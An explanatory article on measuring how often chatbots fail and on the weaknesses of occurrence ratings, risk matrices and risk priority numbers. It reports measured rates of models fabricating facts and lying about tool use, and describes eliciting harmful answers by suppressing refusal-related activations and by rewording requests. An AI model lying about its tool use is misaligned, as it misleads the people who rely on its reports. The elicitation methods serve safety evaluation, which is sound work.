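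Some failure modes may not be on the worksheet at all. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any that occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses, assuming their search catches anything that appears at least ten times. The rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000 for 700,000 conversations, but that applies to a failure the grader is already checking for. An unknown failure mode could have an occurrence rating of 3 and still go unnoticed.

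Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude), an error of up to two or three points on the half-decade scale. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools, which are scarce in WildChat's mostly short chats. An outside auditor would usually have to grade conversations without seeing the models' reasoning, but this increased the average error for misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

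An airline replacing one chatbot with another could do the same with its own logs, which should resemble its future traffic much more closely than WildChat does. It would have to be careful with anything the new chatbot looks up, because the refund page, for example, may have changed since the logged conversation.

### Failures too rare to count

When *p* is below about 1 in 100,000, plain sampling requires a very large number of samples. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this, but each estimates something slightly different from *p*.

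Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that one fixed query produces a harmful answer. These are the results of their repeated-sampling experiment for all five models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one, asked 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
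| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. But 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests comes to over 3 million answers per model.

Importance sampling reduces that number. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, for example by suppressing a pattern associated with refusing, and sample from a blend of the two. Harmful answers are common in these samples, so each one counts for less. Its weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 50,000 and the altered version gives it 1 time in 5. The weight is then 0.00002 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0001. If the answer appears 200 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 200 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

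In the experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't cover much lower probabilities, because each plain sample had only 10,000 answers. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so the airline could not use it on a chatbot it rents from another company. The models tested were small and answered a single message without a separate reasoning stage.

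A precise estimate for one query may also be a poor guide to the next. To test the effect of rewording, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, which moved the rating from 1 to 7. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, which moved the rating from 1 to 10. These are the most harmful of 25 versions, so they exaggerate the typical effect, but a team that wants *p* must still average over many queries and wordings.

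Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a large deployment. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and keep the ten highest. The values of −ln(−ln *p*) for these ten tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to predict the highest probability among many more queries. They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000.

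The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it from the model's output probabilities takes little compute. But a real user might get the same information in other words.

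The result is also a forecast for the worst query, so the team can't enter it directly in the O column. It is more directly relevant to failures that must never happen, because for those the team needs the chance of at least one occurrence. Jones and colleagues also forecast that chance from tests of 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which may not be true once people start looking for weaknesses.

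*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies much rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The failure it measures is very simple, and occurs when the model's most probable next token after a random input is a particular unwanted one. The method breaks this event into steps that are each likely enough to measure easily. If each of six steps has a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the whole event has a 1 in a million chance. Each step brings the model's internal activity closer to the point where the unwanted token becomes the most probable.

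The methods were compared on models with one, two and four layers, using reference answers from more than 4 billion random inputs. That many inputs produce only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, so the reference answer for such an event has a standard error of about 48%. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. The new method was closest to the truth overall, while an older one, QLD, tended to overestimate.

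Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An underestimate can cause a real failure to be missed, while an overestimate wastes testing effort or raises a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. At one setting that earlier researchers used, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is 4.8 times the penalty for one ten times too high. QLD scores better at that setting because it tends to overestimate. With equal penalties, the new method scores better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the other.

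Parulekar and Liu say that their method cannot certify a model as safe, and nobody has shown that it works on large models or ordinary prompts. It would make little difference on the half-decade scale, where every probability below 1 in 316,000 gets a 1, but it would matter on the scale that runs to one in a billion, where the same range covers ratings 1 to 5.

### Recording a range of ratings

A single whole number in the O column can't show whether it came from 50 failures or none. A team can fix this by writing a range beside it:

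1. Record the number of failures, the number of answers, where the queries came from and who or what graded them.
2. Have people check the flagged answers, then calculate the 95% limits. If the grader is known to miss failures, divide both limits by the share it catches.
3. Look up the rating for each limit.
4. If the queries are past traffic and the rating is for a future model, widen the range by one point at each end. That would have covered 19 of the 20 outcomes for GPT-5.4. For public chats, two points would be safer.

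The airline's entry would then read "6 (5–7); 5 invented policies in 10,000 refund questions, flags checked by staff". When a test finds no failures, the number before the brackets has to be based on a nonzero estimate. Williams and colleagues add half a failure and one answer to the counts, which turns 0 in 10,000 into about 1 in 20,000. The entry would then be "4 (1–5)".

Many worksheets have room for only one number, and a cautious team might enter the upper end of the range. That way, nobody can get a low rating by not testing. A run of 100 answers with no failures gets a 9, and the team needs a run of 10,000 with no failures to bring it down to a 5. Using the upper end also guards against ratings that are too low, which are the more dangerous error and seem to be the more common one in forecasts. Of the 11 wrong ratings for GPT-5.4, 9 were too low.

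The drawback of using the upper limit is that the rating then depends on how much a failure mode has been tested as well as how often it occurs. A failure that occurred in none of 100 answers would get a 9, while one that occurred in 500 of 100,000 answers would get an 8. The team would then work first on a problem that may not exist. If it had tested twenty failure modes with 1,000 answers each and found no failures, all twenty would get a 7, and the occurrence ratings would not help it choose between them.

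The upper end of the range is the better choice for failures with a severity of 9 or 10, because overlooking one would be far worse than investigating a false alarm. For other failures, the team should enter the central rating and use the range to decide where to test next. If a row is marked "8 (1–9)", the team should collect more answers before spending money on a repair.

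## How much information does an ordinal rating throw away?

The airline's chatbot gets a 6 on the half-decade scale. Someone who sees only the 6 can tell that *p* is above 1 in 3,160 and no higher than 1 in 1,000, but can't recover the team's measurement of 1 in 2,000. Whether that matters depends on how well the team measured *p* and what the number will be used for.

### At most 3.3 bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A rating from 1 to 10 carries log2 10 ≈ 3.3 bits if all ten ratings are equally common. If a share *q*ᵢ of the rows has rating *i*, the average information per rating is

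*H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log2 *q*ᵢ

and this falls as rows bunch together on a few ratings. They often do. Smith (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found that people in industry tend to place likelihoods near the centre of the scale. Suppose that 40% of a worksheet's rows have a 5, 20% each have a 4 and a 6, and 10% each have a 3 and a 7. Then *H* is about 2.1 bits, hardly more than a scale with four equally common levels would give.

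Of the eight language-model rates in the earlier comparison of scales, six get the top rating of 10 on the half-decade scale, one gets a 9 and one gets at most a 5. A rating therefore carries an average of 1.06 bits of information, slightly more than a coin toss, and 15 of the 28 possible pairs of rates have the same rating.

### How far off a rating can be

The probabilities of two failure modes with the same rating can differ by as much as the width of the band, a factor of 3.16 for ratings 2 to 9 on the half-decade scale. The best way to turn a rating back into a probability is to use the band's geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of its two edges. For a rating of 6, this is 1 in 1,778. The midpoint is wrong by at most a factor of 1.78 (a quarter of a decade). If failure modes are spread evenly over the band on a logarithmic scale, the typical error is a factor of about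 1.33.

Other bands do much worse:

| Band | Highest *p* ÷ lowest *p* | Largest error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Half-decade scale, ratings 2 to 9 | 3.16 | 1.78 |
| One-in-N table, rating 3 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Half-decade scale, rating 10 | 31.6 | 5.6 |
| McDermott's scale, rating 3 | 300 | 17 |
| Half-decade scale, rating 1 | No limit | No limit |

A rating of 1 on the half-decade scale could mean 1 in 400,000 or 1 in 400 billion. The band has no lower edge, so there is no midpoint to use.

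### Edges and rewards

Suppose a team cuts a failure's probability from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴. In a million queries, this prevents 205 of the 310 expected failures, but the rating stays at 5 because both probabilities lie in the same band. A rise from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ would add only 20 expected failures per million queries, yet it would raise the rating to 6.

The rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 also show how ordinal ratings lose information. Compared with the previous model, fabricated facts became about a fifth more common and lying about tools more than tripled, yet both ratings rose by one point. Help with violent wrongdoing fell by 36%, but its rating stayed at 5.

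Moving an edge slightly can change a rating, just as a change in the model can. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Reidar Bratvold, a critic of such scales in the oil industry, found that tiny changes to the edges could reorder the risks. If the airline rounded the edge from 1 in 3,160 to 1 in 3,000, a failure at 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ would drop back to a 5.

A company that rewards teams for lower ratings would therefore reward a fall from 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ but not a fall from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, which is about ten times larger. A team would do best to find failures with probabilities just above a rating boundary and reduce each one slightly. It might also get a lower rating by chance, without reducing anything. If a failure's true probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, a test of 10,000 answers has about a 58% chance of finding three or fewer failures, which gives a rating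 of 5 or lower. A team that runs the test twice and reports the better result has an 82% chance of getting such a rating.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to boundaries in this way. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge, describes studies in which people preferred to move a risk from one coloured cell of a chart to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The studies used colours, not occurrence ratings, but a step from 6 to 5 seems likely to have a similar effect. Accendo Reliability warns that when management attaches serious consequences to a threshold, FMEA teams can lower their ratings slightly to get under it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* adds that experts who know where the boundaries are may do this unconsciously.

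A company could avoid most of this by rewarding the drop in expected failures, *np*, with the test fixed in advance.

### Fifty causes rated 2

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer with probability 5 × 10⁻⁴, which gets an occurrence (O) rating of 6. An engineer then finds 50 separate causes, each responsible for 1 wrong answer in 100,000 queries, and gives each its own row, as the automotive standards require. Each row gets a 2. The chatbot is as unreliable as before, but someone scanning the O column would see nothing worth fixing.

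The Ministry of Defence calls a similar practice "accident splitting" and lists it among the disadvantages of risk matrices. Splitting can happen without any intent to deceive, because a careful team that identifies more causes will produce more rows, with lower ratings, than a careless one.

The earlier remedy for splitting a row by type of query was to divide each group's failures by the number of queries in that group. This doesn't help when a row is split by cause, because all 50 causes act on the same queries.

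Probabilities can be added back together if the events are mutually exclusive, which here means that the engineer assigns each wrong answer to exactly one cause:

50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005

If some answers have two causes, the sum counts them twice and gives an upper limit on the total. There is no such rule for combining ratings. The 50 ratings add up to 100, and their average and maximum are both 2, but none of these numbers is the right rating for the total. Someone who knows the band edges can work out that 50 rows rated 2 must total between about 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 2,000, so the total's rating is 5 or 6. But if the engineer had found 200 causes at 2.5 in a million each, every row would get a 1, and the total could be anything from almost zero to 1 in 1,580 judging from the ratings alone.

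The international standard on risk assessment techniques lists the same limitation for risk matrices. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes the standard's statement that one cannot define some number of low risks as equivalent to a medium risk.

### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and a colour in each cell for the priority. Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known criticism of such grids, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the argument. Cox defines risk as probability times consequence, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks what a matrix would need in order to agree with that product. There are three conditions:

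- Weak consistency: every point in the top category (red) has a higher risk than every point in the bottom one (green).
- Betweenness: a line that rises from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of some other colour, so that a small change can't turn green straight into red.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get equal colours. Cox requires this only for red and green, because no grid can achieve it everywhere. A line of equal risk is a curve along which probability falls as consequence rises, whereas the edges of the cells run straight up and straight across.

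Under these conditions, the left column and the bottom row must be entirely green, and the next column and row can't contain any red. A 3×3 matrix with three colours has only one permitted scheme, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner.

Even this matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A hazard with a probability of 0.99 and a consequence of 0.33 has a risk of 0.33 and is rated green. A hazard with 0.34 for both has a risk of 0.12, about a third as large, but is rated yellow.

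To estimate how often colour can rank two hazards with certainty, suppose that probability and consequence are independent and that hazards are spread evenly over both. Only a pair with one red and one green hazard can be ranked this way. The chance of drawing such a pair from the 3×3 matrix is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. Cox gives less than 10% as an example for typical matrices. Some other pairs may still be ranked correctly, but two hazards of the same colour can only be ranked by guessing, and a yellow hazard may carry more or less risk than a red or green one.

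The ranking can be worse than random if severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. In Cox's example, a 2×2 matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. Hazards with severity between 0.25 and 0.5 fall in the low cell and have risks from 0.125 to 0.141. The rest fall in the two medium cells and have risks below 0.125. Every hazard rated medium therefore has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

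Developers work hardest to prevent the most serious failures, so a chatbot's failure modes probably show this kind of negative correlation too. But real data may be less extreme than Cox's example. Vatanpour and colleagues used a matrix with tenfold frequency bands to rate 12 infections that blood transfusions could spread in Canada. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81. Risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000, yet every infection rated medium had a higher risk than every one rated low. They found a reversal only after adding invented data points, and they concluded that the problem was real but limited in scope.

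In practice, risk matrices often don't meet Cox's conditions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed published risk matrices and found that most of the papers had coloured the cells inconsistently, according to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

The occurrence column alone preserves order better than a matrix does, because a higher *p* never gets a lower rating on the same table. Two failure modes may tie, but they can't be ranked in the wrong order. If failure modes are spread evenly over the half-decade scale's eight inner bands, seven pairs in eight get different ratings, in the right order. In the bunched worksheet described above, about three pairs in four do. Cox's reversals appear when occurrence is combined with severity, as in an RPN.

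### Hubbard and Evans on scoring methods

Douglas Hubbard objects more broadly to any method that replaces a quantity with a score. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Hubbard argues that people understand the same label differently and that the scales add their own errors to those of the experts. Hubbard and Dylan Evans made the case again in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010).

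Much of this applies to ratings based on judgment, such as those under the 2019 automotive handbook. It applies less when a formula computes the rating from a measured *p*, because no one has to interpret a label. The scale itself still adds error, but a team that has *p* can avoid that error by using *p* directly.

### When a band loses little

The best argument for coarse ratings is that the team often doesn't know *p* more precisely than to within a band. If an estimate might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the plausible range spans a factor of four, which is already wider than a half-decade band. If it might be wrong by a factor of five, the range spans a factor of 25, and the rating discards little real knowledge.

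One can put a rough figure on this by asking how many 95% intervals would fit end to end between a probability of 1 and 1 in a million. That is about how many levels the measurement can tell apart:

| Failures found | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Levels in six decades | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 3.1 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 110 | 6.8 |

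A ten-point rating carries 3.3 bits, about as much information as a team gets about the error probability from a test that finds around ten failures. If the test finds 1,000 failures, converting the result to a rating discards half of what the team has learned.

The argument mostly fails for common errors. If OpenAI graded all of the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for fabricated facts, it found about 2,260 cases, and the sampling error is only about 4% either way, though the error from grading mistakes may well be larger. The orthodontic test had only 500 answers, but that was easily enough to distinguish its two overall rates, which are both rated 10.

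When errors are rare, a single rating can overstate how precisely the team knows the error probability *p*. A test that finds 2 failures in 100,000 answers gives a rating of 3, which suggests that the team knows *p* to within a factor of 3.16. But the 95% limits on *p* span a factor of 30, and any rating from 1 to 4 is consistent with them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes both this fault and the opposite one, where the class is wider than the estimate's range and precision is lost.

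The exception among rare errors is the lowest band, which has no lower limit. Suppose a developer uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of one failure at 1 in a million and another at 1 in a billion, each to within a factor of five. Both failures get a rating of 1, even though the estimates, which are poor by most standards, are good enough to show clearly which failure is more common.

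Coarse ratings also have practical advantages. Risk management writer Julian Talbot (2018) says they produce results in the time a workshop allows and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. They may also make small probabilities easier to tell apart. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) cites research in which people treated probabilities from 0 to about 0.05 as zero. Ratings 1 to 9 on the half-decade scale all fall in that range, so a manager might notice the difference between a 7 and a 3 more readily than between 0.002 and 0.00002.

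When data are scarce, Wall would have experts help build a quantitative model instead of asking them for a likelihood directly. He does not accept the usual defence that ratings are then the only option. For a chatbot, the team can often get the data by running the test.

### Writing the probability beside the rating

A team can keep the rating for discussion and sorting, and lose nothing, by recording *p*, its interval and its unit in the columns next to it. Here are the airline's two causes of invented policies, with a line for the failure mode as a whole. The unit is one answer to a refund question, and the test had 10,000 of them:

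| Cause | Failures | *p* | 95% limits | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing policy text | 4 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 980 | 6 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800 | 4 |
| All causes | 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 860 | 6 |

The last line is there because of the splitting problem. Its *p* is the sum of the two above it, but the team has to calculate its limits from the total of five failures. Adding the two upper limits would give about 1 in 630, which is too cautious.

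These columns show a fall from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ even though the rating stays at 5. The limits also show that the 4 in the second row has little support, because it rests on a single failure.

The main risk is that people will take the figures too literally, which Carlson gave as the reason the 2019 handbook dropped frequencies from its main tables. The interval gives some protection, and the Ministry of Defence recommends error bars on risk matrices for a similar reason. Where a rating rests on judgment alone, the team should write "judgment" in the *p* column instead of a number that looks measured.

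Experiments on risk matrices give some support for showing the numbers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with 2,699 people. Matrices were not always better than plain text, but people understood them better when the labels followed the geometric growth of the scale, and there was some evidence that adding likelihood details to the axes might also help. The Winton Centre's leaflet reports that people answered 7 of 18 comparisons correctly with a standard matrix and 11 of 18 with one whose scales and cells grew with the risk. People still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong with the better design, so a team that needs to know which of two failures is more frequent should compare the probabilities themselves.

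## What goes wrong when the occurrence rating is multiplied into a risk priority number?

Comparing the probabilities of two failures shows which happens more often, but a team also has to weigh how much harm each one does and whether anyone will catch it in time. The RPN combines all three as S × O × D. But it can rank the less risky failure higher even when the occurrence ratings correctly order the two by frequency, and changing the occurrence table can change which one ranks first.

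### 1,000 combinations, 120 products

Engineers have known about the RPN's faults for more than twenty years. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, first presented at a conference in 2003, Bowles (2005) objected that the method treats ordinal numbers as quantities, that its scale has gaps, that very different failures can share an RPN, and that a small change in one rating can have a large or a small effect on the RPN.

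Wheeler pointed out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) that three ratings from 1 to 10 can be combined in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products, so 880 of the whole numbers up to 1,000 never occur. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi note in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (2019) that the three highest values are 1,000, 900 and 810. These gaps do not harm a ranking, but they mislead anyone who uses the difference between two RPNs to judge how far apart the risks are. Rows at 1,000 and 900 are 100 points apart, although they differ by only one point on one rating.

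A bigger problem is that different combinations of ratings can give the same RPN. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations. Wheeler uses the example of 360, which comes from 15 combinations. It sounds low on a scale to 1,000 but is higher than the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations. One of the 15 describes a hazardous failure that affects 1 vehicle in 3 without warning and has a moderately high chance of being caught during design. Another describes a flaw in fit and finish that also affects 1 vehicle in 3 but can't be caught during design. A team that followed the RPN would treat the two as equally urgent.

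The effect of a one-point change depends on the other two ratings. Raising S by one point adds 64 to the RPN if O and D are both 8, as Ciani and colleagues calculate, and adds 1 if both are 1. For the airline's chatbot, with S at 6 and D at 8, each additional point of O adds 48.

These problems all come from multiplying numbers that show only order. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) suggests replacing the numbers with letters and asking what B × C would mean, or why the ratings should be multiplied instead of added. Braband, an engineer at Siemens, was criticizing a draft standard for the security of industrial control systems, which multiplied a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5 and divided the result by a "tolerable" risk of 4. The draft was voted down, and Braband thinks its theoretical faults were among the main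 reasons.

### A ranking that changes with the table

Consider two failure modes of a chatbot. Mode A is a dangerous answer, with a severity of 10 and a *p* of 1 in 100,000. Mode B is a wrong answer that causes a minor nuisance, with a severity of 4 and a *p* of 1 in 1,000. Both have a detection rating of 5. Here are their RPNs on the half-decade scale and the five published tables, with the usual rule of rounding up:

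| Occurrence scale | O for A | O for B | RPN of A | RPN of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-decade | 2 | 6 | 100 | 120 | B |
| One-in-N | 3 | 5 | 150 | 100 | A |
| Per-thousand | 1 | 4 | 50 | 80 | B |
| Dieter | 2 | 5 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| McDermott | 4 | 6 | 200 | 120 | A |
| 2008 manual (process) | 3 | 6 | 150 | 120 | A |

The chatbot is the same in every row. B also ranks as more frequent than A in every table, so the disagreement appears only after the multiplication.

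With D equal, A ranks first when 10 times its occurrence rating exceeds 4 times B's, so the order depends on the ratio between the two occurrence ratings. That ratio has no fixed meaning. On the half-decade scale, B's rating of 6 is 3 times A's rating of 2, although B is 100 times as frequent. If the team added one point to every occurrence rating, the order of frequency would stay the same, but the RPNs would become 150 for A and 140 for B, and A would move to the top.

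A team could make this change without noticing. The more cautious edge rule gives a boundary value the higher rating. Both probabilities lie on the edges of half-decade bands, so this rule raises A's rating to 3 and B's to 7. A's RPN is then 150 and B's is 140.

The underlying problem is that the rating scale's zero is arbitrary. A probability has a true zero, but the half-decade formula, 12 + 2 log10 *p*, reaches zero at *p* = 1 in a million only because someone chose the 12. A scale that reached zero at 1 in a billion would use 18 instead, and would rate A at 8 and B at 12. (The arithmetic still works with ratings above 10.) The RPNs would then be 400 and 240. This problem especially affects language models because many of their serious failures have ratings near the bottom of the scale, where one point changes the RPN by the largest proportion. Moving from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, while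 moving from 9 to 10 raises it by 11%.

### Adding the ratings instead

A logarithmic occurrence rating suggests a different calculation. Let *c* be the cost of a failure that reaches the user, and *q* the probability that a failure escapes the controls. Then:

Expected loss per query = *p* × *q* × *c*

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log10(*pqc*) = log10 *p* + log10 *q* + log10 *c*

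If each rating goes up by one point for every half-decade, it equals twice the logarithm of its quantity plus a constant, apart from rounding. The sum of the three ratings is therefore:

S + O + D ≈ 2 log10(*pqc*) + a constant

Each additional point on the sum multiplies the expected loss by about 3.16, so two points multiply it by ten. Braband (2004), in *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, proposed a sum of this kind as the "improved risk priority number". The IEC included it as an alternative RPN in the 2018 edition of its FMEA standard. According to Ciani and colleagues, it is meant for cases where the team can quantify the ratings on logarithmic scales.

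Mode A now scores 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 and mode B scores 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. This agrees with a direct calculation. A is six half-decade steps more severe than B, so each failure causes 1,000 times the loss, but A is 100 times rarer, so its expected loss is 10 times as large. Adding one point to every occurrence rating gives 18 and 16, which leaves the order and the gap unchanged, so the choice of zero on the occurrence scale no longer affects the comparison.

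The sum also shows how badly the RPN can mix large and small risks. Suppose that all three ratings are logarithmic with half-decade steps. Ratings of 10, 10 and 1 give an RPN of 100, as do 4, 5 and 5, but the sums are 21 and 14, so the first expected loss is about 3,160 times the second. Conversely, ratings of 10, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 4, 4 and 4, but their RPNs are 10 and 64. *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation* (Braband, 2012) makes both criticisms of RPNs in general, that risks differing by orders of magnitude can have the same RPN and that similar risks can have different ones.

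### What the sum needs in order to work

Most severity tables were not designed so that each step multiplies the harm by the same factor. One that Franceschini and Galetto (2001) reproduce in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* describes a 4 as a minor nuisance to the customer and a 10 as a hazardous effect, and gives no figure for either. If each step multiplied the harm by 1.5, six steps would make A only about 11 times as harmful as B. Since A is 100 times rarer, B would then have about 9 times the expected loss, but A's sum would still be two points higher. A has the larger expected loss only if the average severity step multiplies the harm by more than about 2.15.

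A team can build a logarithmic severity scale, but the nine half-decade steps from 1 to 10 cover a factor of only about 31,600. If a 10 stands for a loss of $10 million, a 1 stands for about $316, and the scale can't separate a $5 annoyance from a $300 refund. The team could add more levels, since ratings can be added even if the three scales have different lengths. In Braband's 2012 method for railways, typical harm, measured as a count of deaths and weighted injuries, rises tenfold between most severity classes, from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1, and then to 5 in the top class.

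The detection rating has to change too. On a half-decade scale it would be D = ⌈10 + 2 log10 *q*⌉, with a minimum of 1, where *q* is the fraction of failures that escape the check. A check that catches 80% of failures gets a 9, and one that catches 99% gets a 6. The airline's staff read 1 conversation in 100, so about 99% of the invented policies escape them, and the row's detection rating should be 10 instead of 8. Adding a conventional detection rating to a logarithmic O may greatly exaggerate what a control achieves.

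Controls that fail together need a further correction. Braband's railway method gives each control points for the risk it removes, with each point representing half a decade (a factor of about 3.2), and deducts points if the control depends on earlier ones. A control worth three points on its own counts for only one if its dependence is high. If two graders based on the same model check a chatbot's answers, the second might well miss the same subtle falsehoods as the first, so a team shouldn't give it full points.

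Ciani and colleagues consider duplicates the main drawback of the sum. It has only 28 possible values, from 3 to 30, and as many as 75 combinations of ratings share a single value. This objection is weaker when all three ratings are properly logarithmic, because rows with the same sum then have roughly the same expected loss and should tie. Duplicates are a fault if the ratings are not logarithmic, or if the team wants to treat a rare disaster differently from a common nuisance with the same expected loss.

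Rounding is a more serious problem. Each rating covers a 3.16-fold range, so two rows with identical ratings between 2 and 9 can differ in expected loss by a factor of up to about 32. A row that leads by two points, as A does, can therefore have the smaller expected loss if the underlying values lie at different places in their ranges. Only a lead of at least three points guarantees the order.

Other formulas reduce the number of ties without fixing the arithmetic. Ciani and colleagues describe one that raises 3 to the power of each rating and adds the results, which gives 220 different values. Another multiplies O × D by a constant raised to the power S. Both spread the scores over a far wider range than the RPN does, and Ciani and colleagues found the results hard to interpret. Taking the logarithm of the RPN compresses the scale to between 0 and 3 but doesn't change the ranking. They concluded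 that no alternative fixes every problem and that the ordinary RPN is still suitable in many real cases. That seems too generous to the RPN when a chatbot's O comes from a measured *p*, because the team then has the information to do better.

### A severe failure at one in a million

A third failure mode, C, has the same severity and detection ratings as A (10 and 5) but a *p* of one in a million. It happens about 1,000 times a day at a billion queries a day. The half-decade formula gives it an occurrence rating of 0, which the lower limit raises to 1, so its RPN is 50. Mode B's RPN is 120, although the two have the same expected loss under the logarithmic assumptions.

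| Method | Result for C | Result if *p* were 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| RPN | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of ratings | 16 | 16 |
| Sum with no lower limit on O | 15 | 9 |
| Action priority | Low | Low |
| Severity-first code | 513 | 513 |
| Criticality matrix | The cell for S = 10, O = 1 | The same cell |
| Expected loss | 1 in a million × *q* × *c* | A thousandth of that |

Removing the lower limit helps the sum because zero and negative ratings can still be added. Mode C's sum is then 15, the same as B's. A negative rating would make no sense in an RPN, which is a product.

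#### Action priority

The 2019 automotive handbook's table of action priorities gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A High priority requires either an improvement or a strong written justification for the existing controls, a Medium should have one or the other, and a Low requires nothing (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). SAE International's standard allows either this method or the RPN.

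The table separates many cases that the RPN lumps together. Barsalou compares two rows with an RPN of 120. The first has ratings of 10, 6 and 2 for severity, occurrence and detection, and gets a High. The second has 2, 6 and 10, and gets a Low. For modes A and B, no occurrence scale makes B more urgent than A:

| Occurrence scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-decade | Medium | Medium | Low |
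| One-in-N | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Per-thousand | Low | Low | Low |
| Dieter | Medium | Low | Low |
| McDermott | High | Medium | High |
| 2008 manual (process) | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Mode C, however, can get any of the three priorities. An occurrence rating of 1 produces a Low at every severity and detection rating. This makes sense in the handbook, where a 1 means that the design or process has made the failure impossible. But it is dangerous if the 1 comes from the half-decade scale, because there it means only that *p* is no higher than 1 in 316,000. A team that uses the handbook's priorities with the half-decade scale should enter at least a 2 for any failure that can still happen. Mode C would then be Medium, or High if its detection rating were 7 or more.

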